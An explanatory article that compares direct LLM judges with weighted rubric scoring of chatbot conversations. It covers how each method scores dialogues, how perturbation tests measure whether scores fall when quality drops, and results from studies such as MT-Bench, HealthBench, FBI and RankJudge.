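# Direct model judges and rubric scoring of conversations: how well each detects changes in quality

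## How direct judging and rubric scoring work

Automatic evaluation of conversations means scoring what a chatbot wrote without having a person read every exchange. The scorer is now usually another large language model (LLM), and researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge. A direct judge reads the conversation and gives it one overall score, or picks the better of two conversations. Rubric scoring normally uses a language model too, but collects a separate verdict on each of a set of written criteria and combines the verdicts by a stated rule. Developers use these scores to decide whether a new version of a chatbot is better or worse than the old one, so a score that doesn't fall when quality drops is of little use to them.

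### Why language models grade conversations

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words a text shares with a reference answer, but most conversations have no reference answer. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, points out that even where one exists, these metrics separate bad systems from good ones but fail to rank the good ones against each other.

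In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) observed that multiple-choice knowledge tests did not effectively distinguish chat-tuned models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the tuned ones. In their example, two models answered a question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, and the user then asked for three ways this affects daily life. The base model repeated itself about the money supply, while the tuned model explained interest rates, inflation and employment. Human raters see the difference at once, but human rating is slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a substitute.

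### What the judge reads

An invented dialogue of six turns, one per message, shows what a judge has to work with. In turn 1 a user writes that she is vegetarian and wants a restaurant for a birthday dinner. The assistant asks about neighborhood and budget in turn 2, and she answers in turn 3. In turn 4 the assistant asks whether she prefers somewhere lively or quiet. She chooses quiet in turn 5 and asks for one name. In turn 6 the assistant warmly recommends a steakhouse, praises its low lighting and wine list, and adds a booking tip.

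Turn 6 is a good reply on its own, so a judge that receives only turns 5 and 6 cannot find the fault. *SKG-Eval* (2026) used this kind of judge as a baseline, with GPT-4o rating each response from 1 to 5 without access to the dialogue history. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 for single turns and from 0.49 to 0.60 for whole sessions. This suggests that much of what human raters reward is visible in the reply itself, and that a judge's ratings can correlate fairly well with human ratings even when it cannot detect conflicts with earlier turns.

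Other judges score a single reply but also receive the turns before it. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for deciding which model should answer each turn, scores every reply from 1 to 10 this way. To reduce costs, it cuts each earlier message to 1,000 characters, so the judge might not see a dietary remark at the end of a long first message.

The largest unit a judge can assess is the whole dialogue. The judge in *RankJudge* (2026) reads two complete conversations and picks the one with the better assistant overall. Zheng and colleagues found that the prompt's layout matters even when a conversation has only two user questions. When they split the questions into separate prompts, GPT-4 struggled to locate the assistant's previous response. They greatly reduced the problem by putting both full conversations into one prompt and instructing GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

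### Direct judging, step by step

MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, contains 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. To grade one answer, the judge model receives the question, the answer and instructions to act as an impartial judge and consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract.

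The pairwise prompt lists the same six factors and presents two answers, and the judge chooses A, B or a tie. The prompt also includes a warning not to let length influence the choice, to counter verbosity bias, which is the tendency to score longer text higher when the extra length adds nothing. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the positions were swapped only 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and declared a win only when the same answer won both times.

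Pairwise judging can require many comparisons because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may not reflect subtle differences between two answers.

A judge does not have to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The simplest judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, states a preference with no explanation. Another writes its own answer to the question before comparing the candidates. Working out an answer first can help when answers are either right or wrong. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect math answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had produced separately.

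To check the judge against people, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. Leaving out ties, pairwise GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of first-turn answers, and the humans agreed with each other on 81%, where chance would give 50%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against a chance level of 33%. The figures without ties are better known, but they leave out the cases where quality is close. Agreement rose from about 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models widened. These results are good evidence that a direct judge can sort strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence that it will notice one bad recommendation in an otherwise pleasant conversation.

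### G-Eval's weighted score

A single whole number is a coarse measurement. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, described two symptoms. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and models tend to return integers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. Their remedy uses the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

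Here $s_i$ is one of the permitted scores and $p(s_i)$ is its probability. If a judge gives one reply a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 3, the weighted score is 3.6. If it gives another reply a 90% probability of scoring 4 and a 10% probability of scoring 5, the weighted score is 4.1. Taking the most likely score would give both replies a 4. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings and used their frequencies instead.

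G-Eval also has the model write its own list of evaluation steps before scoring, based on the evaluator's definition of one quality, such as coherence. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses with human ratings on four qualities, the GPT-4 version reached an average rank correlation of 0.588 with the human ratings, compared with 0.417 for UniEval, an earlier trained evaluator. In tests on news summaries, the weighting raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. G-Eval scores one quality at a time rather than giving an overall verdict, but the weighting formula works for any numerical rating.

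Later papers tested and revised both protocols. On *JudgeBench*, a GPT-4o judge that first writes its own reference answer scored only 56.57 overall, far below what the agreement figures from MT-Bench might suggest. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the score is more useful as a warning about easy test sets than as a measure of current judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) returned to the problem of coarse scores and argued that reducing a distribution to its most likely value is a main source of inconsistent comparisons. It recommends using the expected value, as G-Eval does. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested that choice and found the mean more accurate than the most likely value in 92 of 120 cases. It also found that, with the mean, judges that skipped the reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases, contrary to the usual practice of asking for reasoning first.

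### Rubric scoring

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where it means a teacher's marking scheme. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly. It sorts methods by how finely they divide quality. MT-Bench is holistic because it gives one overall judgment, G-Eval is analytic because it scores each dimension, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, is atomic because each criterion is a small yes-or-no proposition.

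To score a conversation this way, an evaluator needs criteria, a scale for each criterion and usually a weight for each. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for this type of grading, distinguish binary criteria (met or not met), ordinal criteria with ordered levels, and nominal criteria with unordered categories. Every possible verdict receives a value between 0 and 1. The basic rule is then a weighted average:

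$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is the verdict on it. Weights express priorities. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that Rao and Callison-Burch used, gives a weight of 1 to something nice to have and 3 to a core finding. If all weights are equal, $S$ for yes-or-no criteria is simply the share of criteria that the reply meets.

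Applying this rule involves further choices. When a judge can't assess a criterion, *Autorubric* lets the evaluator either drop it from the calculation or count it as zero, which can produce quite different scores from the same verdicts. To average over many conversations, Malaquias Junior and colleagues pool all verdicts in the benchmark, so a conversation with twenty criteria counts for more than one with five. HealthBench scores each conversation first and gives every conversation equal weight.

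#### Negative points in HealthBench

HealthBench appeared in 2025 with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, all the work of 262 physicians. The judge grades one reply, the answer to the last message of the conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things a reply should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring rule for conversation $i$ as

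$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

with $z_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Meeting a negative criterion means that the bad behavior is present. Negative points enter the numerator only. The denominator is the best attainable total, because including the penalties there would make no sense: a rubric with ten positive and ten negative points would divide by zero.

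In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues test their own company's clinical assistant. In one example, a clinician writes that a hemophilia patient has a joint bleed that will not stop and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The rubric gives 10 points for an instruction to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for specific dosing of the clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but did not give the dosing or tell the user to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. This one omission lowers the score by 0.80 because the assistant misses the 10 points for the instruction and also incurs the 10-point deduction.

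Published accounts differ on how to handle scores below zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* averages the raw scores and then limits the average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues limits each reply's score before averaging. Two replies scoring −0.12 and 0.68 average 0.28 under the first method and 0.34 under the second. Limiting each score also hides further decline, since a reply already at zero can get worse without its score changing.

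#### A weighted rubric for whole dialogues

HealthBench grades a final reply. A recent example for complete dialogues comes from Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, a November 2026 benchmark of assistants that look things up with software tools across three successive requests. Their rubric has five aspects:

- correctness of the final answer against the tool evidence (weight 0.30)
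- consistency between the assistant's claims and the tool outputs (0.20)
- relevance to the user's request (0.20)
- efficiency in tool calls and turns (0.20)
- adaptability to clarifications and corrections (0.10)

The judge scores each aspect in a separate call, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and adds a brief justification. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, averaged 0.861 on correctness, 0.924 on consistency, 0.771 on relevance, 0.696 on efficiency and 0.802 on adaptability. Its weighted sum was 0.817, the highest of the nine models in the test.

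Correctness has the largest stated weight in the total, but efficiency was the largest source of differences between models because their efficiency scores were much further apart. This may help explain an awkward result for GPT-5.4-mini, which was second-worst at completing users' requests, with a success rate of 56.3%. Agreement between the judge and human annotators on the five aspects was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether the assistant had resolved a request was 0.68.

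### Three choices that are often confused

Rubric methods differ in whether the criteria change from one conversation to the next. Gholami and colleagues use a fixed rubric, which scores every dialogue on the same five aspects. HealthBench and *Prosa* use instance-specific rubrics, with separate criteria for each conversation. A fixed rubric takes little work to create and makes totals easy to compare, but its criteria have to be general, while instance-specific criteria can cover exactly what a particular user needed.

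In per-criterion judging, the model receives each criterion in a separate call. In whole-rubric judging, it receives the full list at once and still returns one verdict per criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses per-criterion judging for its main results, following work that recommends separate calls to guard against the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the verdicts on individual criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues chose whole-rubric judging to save money. Their rubrics initially averaged 12.9 criteria, so separate calls would have meant processing each conversation about thirteen times. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* calls whole-rubric judging "holistic", a word most other work reserves for a single overall score.

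Rubrics also differ in who writes the criteria. Physicians wrote those for HealthBench. For *Prosa*, GPT-5.2 wrote them after receiving the conversation and three sample replies from strong models. Chen and colleagues also describe criteria that people and models write together. Models write criteria quickly, but their output needs checking. Malaquias Junior and colleagues discarded 34.9% of their 12,920 criteria, including some that every tested model passed, some that every model failed, and some whose verdict changed when they repeated the same evaluation.

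These choices can be made independently. HealthBench and *Prosa* both use instance-specific criteria, but HealthBench uses human authors and separate calls, while *Prosa* uses a model as author and a single call. When two studies disagree about whether rubrics work, the reason may be that they tested different combinations.

### Prompts that fall between the two methods

Direct judging and rubric scoring overlap. The MT-Bench prompt lists six qualities, but the judge returns one number, which doesn't show how much each quality counted, if at all. In WildBench, another benchmark of real user chats, the judge receives a checklist for the specific task as guidance and then gives a single score from 1 to 10, according to Malaquias Junior and colleagues. *RankJudge* adds definitions of seven types of flaw to the prompt, but the judge still chooses between A and B.

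In practice, a method counts as rubric scoring if its output includes a verdict for each criterion and a stated rule combines those verdicts. If the criteria appear only in the instructions, the model weighs them internally, and the method is closer to direct judging no matter how many criteria there are.

### One dialogue, scored both ways

The example of the vegetarian user and the steakhouse shows the difference. We can compare it with a second version of the dialogue, in which the assistant recommends a quiet vegetarian restaurant at turn 6 in equally warm terms. All the numbers that follow are illustrative.

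A direct judge that sees all six turns might give the vegetarian version 9 out of 10. The prompt doesn't guarantee a particular score for the steakhouse version. The judge might write that the reply is friendly, specific and within budget and give it an 8, or it might connect turn 6 with turn 1 and give it a 3.

An instance-specific rubric for the same dialogue could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Steakhouse | Vegetarian restaurant |
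|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the diet from turn 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits the neighborhood and budget from turn 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Is quiet, as she asked in turn 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives one name only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score $S$ | 12 | 7/12 = 0.58 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

The drop is large because the rubric's author included a criterion for the diet and gave it a high weight. With equal weights, the steakhouse version would score 4 out of 5, or 0.80. Without the diet criterion, it would score 1.00, and the rubric would do worse than the direct judge that took off a single point. A HealthBench-style penalty of 5 points for recommending a place unsuited to her diet would lower the score to 2/12, or 0.17. The fixed rubric of Gholami and colleagues has no item for dietary needs, so the error would probably be scored under relevance. If relevance fell to 0.25 and the other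 four aspects stayed at 1, the total would be 0.85.

A direct judge's score of 8 out of 10 and a rubric score of 0.58 are on different scales, so the lower number does not by itself make the rubric the better detector. The methods can be compared fairly by how far each one's score falls from the undamaged version of a conversation to the damaged one, and whether that fall is larger than the variation from grading the same conversation twice.

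## What sensitivity means and how altered conversations measure it

To test whether a score falls when quality falls, researchers need pairs of conversations in which they already know which one is worse. They usually start from a good conversation and make one controlled edit, called a perturbation. The score should fall after a damaging edit, such as replacing the vegetarian restaurant with a steakhouse, and stay the same after a harmless one, such as rewording the recommendation without changing its content.

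Sensitivity is how reliably the score falls after a damaging edit, compared with the score's random variation. Invariance is how reliably the score stays the same after a harmless edit. A judge needs both, and each is easy to achieve without the other. A judge that gives every conversation an 8 is perfectly invariant but never detects damage. If a judge instead takes off two points for any change, it detects every damaging edit but also lowers the score for harmless ones.

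Test suites therefore include both kinds of edit. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates edits that should reverse a judge's decision, and also changes to layout, wording and length that keep the facts and should not affect the score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared seven judges this way, with each set to keep its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, they kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that changed the quality under test. A judge's stability may therefore just reflect a failure to detect changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the edits that changed quality.

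"Sensitivity" has no fixed meaning in this literature. *VoirDire* (2026) uses it to mean the average change in score after a harmless rewrite, such as adding formatting or a citation, so lower sensitivity is better by that definition.

### Agreement, repeatability and validity

A judge agrees with human raters when its scores rise and fall with theirs across a set of conversations. Measuring this agreement is the most common way to check a judge, but a judge can agree closely with people and still have very poor sensitivity. Suppose half of a test set comes from a strong chatbot whose conversations people rate 8, and half from a weak one whose conversations they rate 4. One in ten of each chatbot's conversations contains a defect that lowers its rating by 2 points. A judge that always gives the strong chatbot 8 and the weak one 4 would correlate with the human ratings at 0.96, where 1 is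 perfect, without detecting any of the defects.

Repeatability means that a judge gives the same conversation the same score each time. Validity means that the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemini rated naturalness consistently but did not measure what human experts meant by it. Gemini rated 660 dialogue responses under four different prompts. The four sets of naturalness ratings agreed with each other at 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three human experts agreed with each other at only 0.50. Agreement between Gemini and the experts ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the prompt.

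In the same experiment, the judge was also sensitive to something other than the quality of the responses. Chaudhary and colleagues left the responses unchanged but told Gemini that a human expert had already rated them, and gave it a false rating from the opposite end of the scale. Only 26% of the scores for overall quality stayed the same, and agreement with the real experts fell to −0.68, which means that the judge now tended to contradict them.

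### Five measures

For conversation $i$ out of $N$, let $q_i$ be the score of the original and $p_i$ the score of the damaged version. The simplest measure is the mean drop:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - p_i)$$

The mean drop has no meaning until we know how much the score moves by itself. Dividing by the noise gives a standardized drop:

$$d = \frac{D}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores when the judge grades the same conversation many times. Two single gradings each carry this noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $d = 1$, the average drop is therefore smaller than the typical random difference between two gradings of one conversation. Grading each version $k$ times and averaging reduces the noise in the difference to $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$.

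The detection rate is the share of damaged conversations that score below their originals:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[q_i > p_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a miss. This is the right way to treat ties when the question is whether a developer would notice the damage, since two scores of 8 would tell her nothing. But a judge whose scores are pure noise, with few ties, would still reach an $R$ of about 50%. The detection rate needs a comparison with the false-alarm rate, which is the same calculation on $M$ harmless edits with scores $h_i$:

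$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[q_i > h_i]$$

If $R$ is 70% and $F$ is 45%, the judge lowers its score only somewhat more often after real damage than after a harmless edit. Scores can also rise after a harmless edit. $F$ doesn't count these increases, but the average absolute change includes them.

The last measure is the slope of the score against the amount of damage. It is the value of $b$ in the best-fitting line $\bar{y}(s) = a - bs$, where $s$ is the amount of damage and $\bar{y}(s)$ is the average score at that amount. Measuring it requires edits of different strengths. *BabelJudge* (2026) has five edits with adjustable severity: cutting the last sentences, shuffling sentences, corrupting numbers, deleting names, and padding the text with repeated sentences. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) corrupts movie reviews at four levels, from no damage to the maximum.

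A judge can detect damage reliably even if its scores change too little as the damage increases. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most combinations of model and prompt counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six. A quality score based on those counts would understate the difference between a mediocre report and a terrible one.

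None of these formulas accounts for how serious a defect is. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants faults in the work of clinical AI agents and separately reports the missed faults that could do the most harm, because a good overall detection rate could hide them.

False alarms are also harder to count than the formula suggests, because the supposedly undamaged text may have its own faults. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had people review 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided a planted false claim. The reviewers found no false alarms. In 22 answers the judge had found a different, real error, two were labeling mistakes, and one was unclear.

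Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, the same judge scored 0.939 on pairs with constructed errors and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. Each constructed pair contained exactly one error, while a real note often contains several. Detection rates from altered conversations are better for comparing two judges than for predicting how many defects either would catch in use.

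### Why raw drops are not comparable

The same drop in score can mean different things for a direct judge and a checklist, even when both use the same scale. Subtracting 1 from a direct judge's 1–10 score and dividing by 9 converts it to a checklist's 0–1 scale, so a fall from 9 to 8 becomes a drop of 0.11. But many direct judges use only the top few points of their scale, so a one-point fall can be a strong signal. The size of a checklist's drop depends on the weights its author chose, as the restaurant rubric showed.

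Rescaling can't add information to the score either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a GPT-5 judge whose scores fell into 20 levels. The judge got the direction of a difference right in 66.3% of cases, and in 66.5% after its scores were recalibrated without changing their order. This kind of rescaling can't separate two texts that receive the same score.

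Coarse scales also make small average drops look more precise than they are. Gholami and colleagues use a five-level scale with steps of 0.25, so the average for an aspect falls by 0.01 if 4 dialogues in 100 each drop one step. They therefore do not treat small gaps in the second decimal place as meaningful.

### The vegetarian dialogue in numbers

Suppose we grade each of three versions of the dialogue five times with a direct judge and five times with the five-criterion rubric from the restaurant example. In the original, the assistant recommends the vegetarian restaurant. In the damaged version, it recommends the steakhouse, and the harmless version rewords the original. The scores are invented, and five gradings would be too few for a real study.

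| | Direct judge (1–10) | Rubric (points out of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 11, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Steakhouse | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 12 |
| Reworded original | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 11, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Mean drop $D$ | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean drop on a 0–1 scale | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Noise $\sigma$ | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Standardized drop $d$ | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Detection rate $R$ | 72% | 80% |
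| False-alarm rate $F$ | 32% | 16% |

The noise is the pooled standard deviation of the original and steakhouse scores. The two rates come from comparing every grading of the original with every grading of the other version, 25 pairs in all. With the direct judge, the original scores higher than the steakhouse version in 18 pairs, the two tie in six, and the steakhouse version wrongly scores higher in one.

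On the 0–1 scale, the rubric score drops almost three times as much as the direct judge's. After dividing by the noise, the rubric's drop is only about 1.7 times as large, and its detection rate is only 8 percentage points higher. The rubric's advantage is smaller on these two measures because the model wrongly passed the diet criterion in the fifth steakhouse grading. That criterion is worth 5 points, so the error raised the total from 7 to 12.

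Doubling the weight of the diet criterion to 10 raises the drop on the 0–1 scale from 0.32 to 0.46, which makes the rubric look much better. But the standardized drop barely moves, from 2.4 to 2.5, and the detection rate stays at 80%, because the weight doesn't affect how accurately the model reads the dialogue.

We could measure a slope by adding faults one at a time. If the assistant also ignored the user's budget, and then chose a noisy place too, the direct judge's average score might fall from 9 with no faults to 8 with one, 7.5 with two and 7 with three. The fitted slope would be a drop of 0.65 points per fault. The first fault lowers the score by a full point and each later one by half a point, so this judge would be better at telling good conversations from flawed ones than at telling flawed conversations from worse ones.

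### Altered dialogues in 2023

An early large test of language models on damaged dialogues came from Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*. They first measured how well 30 models agreed with existing ratings of dialogues, then took seven of the stronger ones and tested them on 14 types of damaging edit. Half of the edits changed a single response and half changed a whole dialogue. A detection counted only if the score fell by more than a threshold, which was between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the edit:

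$$y_i = \mathbf{1}[q_i - p_i > \theta]$$

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 rate several qualities and overall quality from 1 to 5 in one reply, and averaged the ratings over five runs. For the open models, they asked a yes-or-no question about each quality and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For each edit, they checked only the score for the quality it should have lowered, so a shuffled dialogue had to lose points for coherence. The models were not strictly direct judges, because they rated each quality separately, but they had no specific criteria to check.

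The table gives the percentage of damaged texts that three of the models detected.

| Edit | Quality it should lower | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single response** | | | | |
| Random response | Relevance | 62.3 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Pronoun replaced | Relevance | 38.8 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| Name replaced | Relevance | 39.1 | 16.0 | 33.7 |
| Contradiction | Relevance | 52.9 | 10.2 | 52.9 |
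| Repetition | Understandability | 12.7 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| Unnatural paraphrase | Understandability | 30.7 | 45.1 | 6.5 |
| Dull response | Interestingness | 43.3 | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Dull response | Specificity | 41.1 | 26.4 | 16.6 |
| Average | | 40.1 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
| **Whole dialogue** | | | | |
| Order shuffled | Coherence | 44.0 | 53.5 | 15.5 |
| Utterance replaced | Coherence | 49.0 | 73.0 | 7.5 |
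| Generic utterance | Engagingness | 29.5 | 14.5 | 62.0 |
| Self-contradiction | Engagingness | 36.5 | 7.5 | 53.5 |
| Utterance duplicated | Engagingness | 23.0 | 9.5 | 66.5 |
| Repeating the other speaker | Engagingness | 28.5 | 9.0 | 44.5 |
| Content reduced | Informativeness | 35.5 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| Generic utterance | Informativeness | 33.0 | 6.5 | 36.5 |
| Average | | 34.9 | 22.2 | 38.6 |

ChatGPT is an example of a judge that agrees well with humans but can detect changes poorly. Its ratings of whole dialogues correlated with human ratings at 0.715 for overall quality and 0.647 for engagingness. But when an edit made a dialogue less engaging, ChatGPT's engagingness score fell far enough to count as detection in only about 10% of cases. It did much better on coherence, probably because a reply in the wrong place is obvious from the lines around it.

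A developer who chose between judges by their agreement figures would also have picked the worse one for finding damaged dialogues. Across the five dialogue qualities, ChatGPT's average correlation was 0.644 and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's was 0.522, yet the LLaMA model detected 38.6% of damaged dialogues and ChatGPT only 22.2%. Part of that difference may come from the scoring method, since a probability can shift slightly when a rating from 1 to 5 stays the same. All these models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about judges in 2026.

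### The FBI study of blind spots

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested single answers rather than dialogues, but they varied how they asked the judge, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Their test set, FBI, has 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories. Of these, 516 have harmless edits, including paraphrases that keep every fact. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and most of the edits, and graduate students vetted the damaging ones. The damaging edits affect long-form writing, facts, instruction following or reasoning, for example by misspelling a word, changing a date, ignoring a format or using a wrong formula.

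GPT-4 Turbo judged answers using five prompts for scoring one answer, five for choosing between two, and one that supplied the original answer as a reference. The table shows the percentage of damaged answers that the judge missed under eight of these prompts. For single answers, a miss means the score did not change. For pairs, it means the judge did not choose the original, and with a reference, it means the damaged answer received full marks.

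| Prompt | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73 | 67 | 71 | 22 | 83 |
| Explanation and score | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| Grading guide | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| One named quality | 83 | 74 | 75 | 43 | 96 |
| Named quality and guide | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |
| Pair, with explanation | 77 | 46 | 67 | 35 | 74 |
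| Pair, named quality and rules | 64 | 42 | 61 | 32 | 72 |
| Reference answer | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 63 |

For single answers, the prompts with a grading guide or a named quality missed the most changes. The guide only told the model how to choose one score, so this was still direct judging, and the result isn't evidence against rubric scoring. The two guide prompts also used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

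The guide looks better when harmless edits are considered along with missed errors. With the plain explanation prompt, the score changed for 46% of the factual errors and 29% of the harmless edits, a gap of 17 points. With the guide, it changed for 27% and 4%, a gap of 23 points. The guide also had the larger gap for instruction following and reasoning, but the smaller one for writing. Much of the guide's apparent failure to detect errors came from the score changing less often in general, whether the edit was harmful or harmless.

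Detailed rules helped somewhat when the judge compared two answers and had a named quality to consider. A reference answer helped far more, although most open-ended conversations have none. A reference answer could also make a judge too strict. With one, Llama 3 70B gave full marks to at most 5% of the damaged answers in any group, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless edits.

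Doddapaneni and colleagues also looked at the judge's explanations in cases where the score had not changed. Sometimes the judge had described the error correctly but not lowered the score. Most of the missed errors were not mentioned in the explanations either, so reading the explanations would have caught only a small share of them.

### RankJudge: one flaw in a multi-turn conversation

For more recent judges and whole conversations, the most detailed evidence comes from *RankJudge*, from May 2026. Its pairs are conversations about the same document, drawn from machine learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. In the worse conversation, exactly one assistant turn has a flaw of one of seven types:

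- contradicting an earlier turn
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganized reply
- inventing an answer that the document does not support
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing a question that the document answers

GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately. They share a topic but not their wording, so a judge cannot find the flaw by looking for the passage that differs. The instructions also required the flawed turn to match the tone and length of the others. The steakhouse recommendation would fit the fifth type, because the assistant drops a restriction from turn 1 but the reply is still pleasant and plausible.

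A verdict is correct only if the judge picks the better conversation, names the flawed turn and identifies the type of flaw:

$$c = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}=y^* \land \hat{r}=r^* \land \hat{t}=t^*]$$

Hats mark the judge's answers and stars mark the true ones. With three turns and seven types, a random guess at all three parts would be right once in 42 tries, compared with once in two for the choice of conversation alone. In one example about a Monsanto filing, 17 of the 21 judges chose the better conversation, but only 13 got all three parts right.

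Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed automatic checks that the flaw was present, was in the right turn and was the only one. The researchers then cut these to 652 by removing 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong, 17 that people had marked as ambiguous or mislabeled, and the 34 hardest, where labeling errors were most common. Because of this filtering, the results are good for ranking judges but do not show how often judges would detect flaws in natural conversations. The checks also removed many subtle cases. Of the 174 pairs meant to include a disorganized reply, 130 failed the check that the flaw was present, often because the reply was still too clear.

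*RankJudge* gives both judges and pairs a rating on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. A judge with rating $R_j$ should get a pair with rating $R_q$ right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}$$

The 21 judges' ratings ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The hardest flaw was failing to ask for clarification, with a median rating of 1525, followed by disorganized replies at 1475. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest, both at 849. The formula implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro would get about 92% of typical missed clarifications fully right, compared with about 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the middle of the table at 1505, and about 1% for gpt-oss-20b. For typical invented answers, the same three judges would get over 99%, 98% and 38% fully right.

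Weak judges often found the right conversation and turn but labeled the flaw as evasion regardless of its actual type. Leaving the type of flaw out of the test narrowed the gaps between judges but hardly changed their ranking. None of four revised prompts, including one with explicit decision rules, made Claude Opus 4.7 as accurate as the older Opus 4.6 was with the standard prompt.

The model that writes the test also affects how some judges rank. When Opus 4.7 generated a second set of pairs, it rose from 11th to 3rd place as a judge, while GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The order of the other 19 judges stayed almost the same.

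In a smaller experiment, the judges read the conversations in 100 of the pairs one at a time and scored each from 1 to 10. This is closer to how a developer would use a direct judge. The average gap between the scores of the good and flawed conversations was more than 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less than 1 point for each of the three weakest judges.

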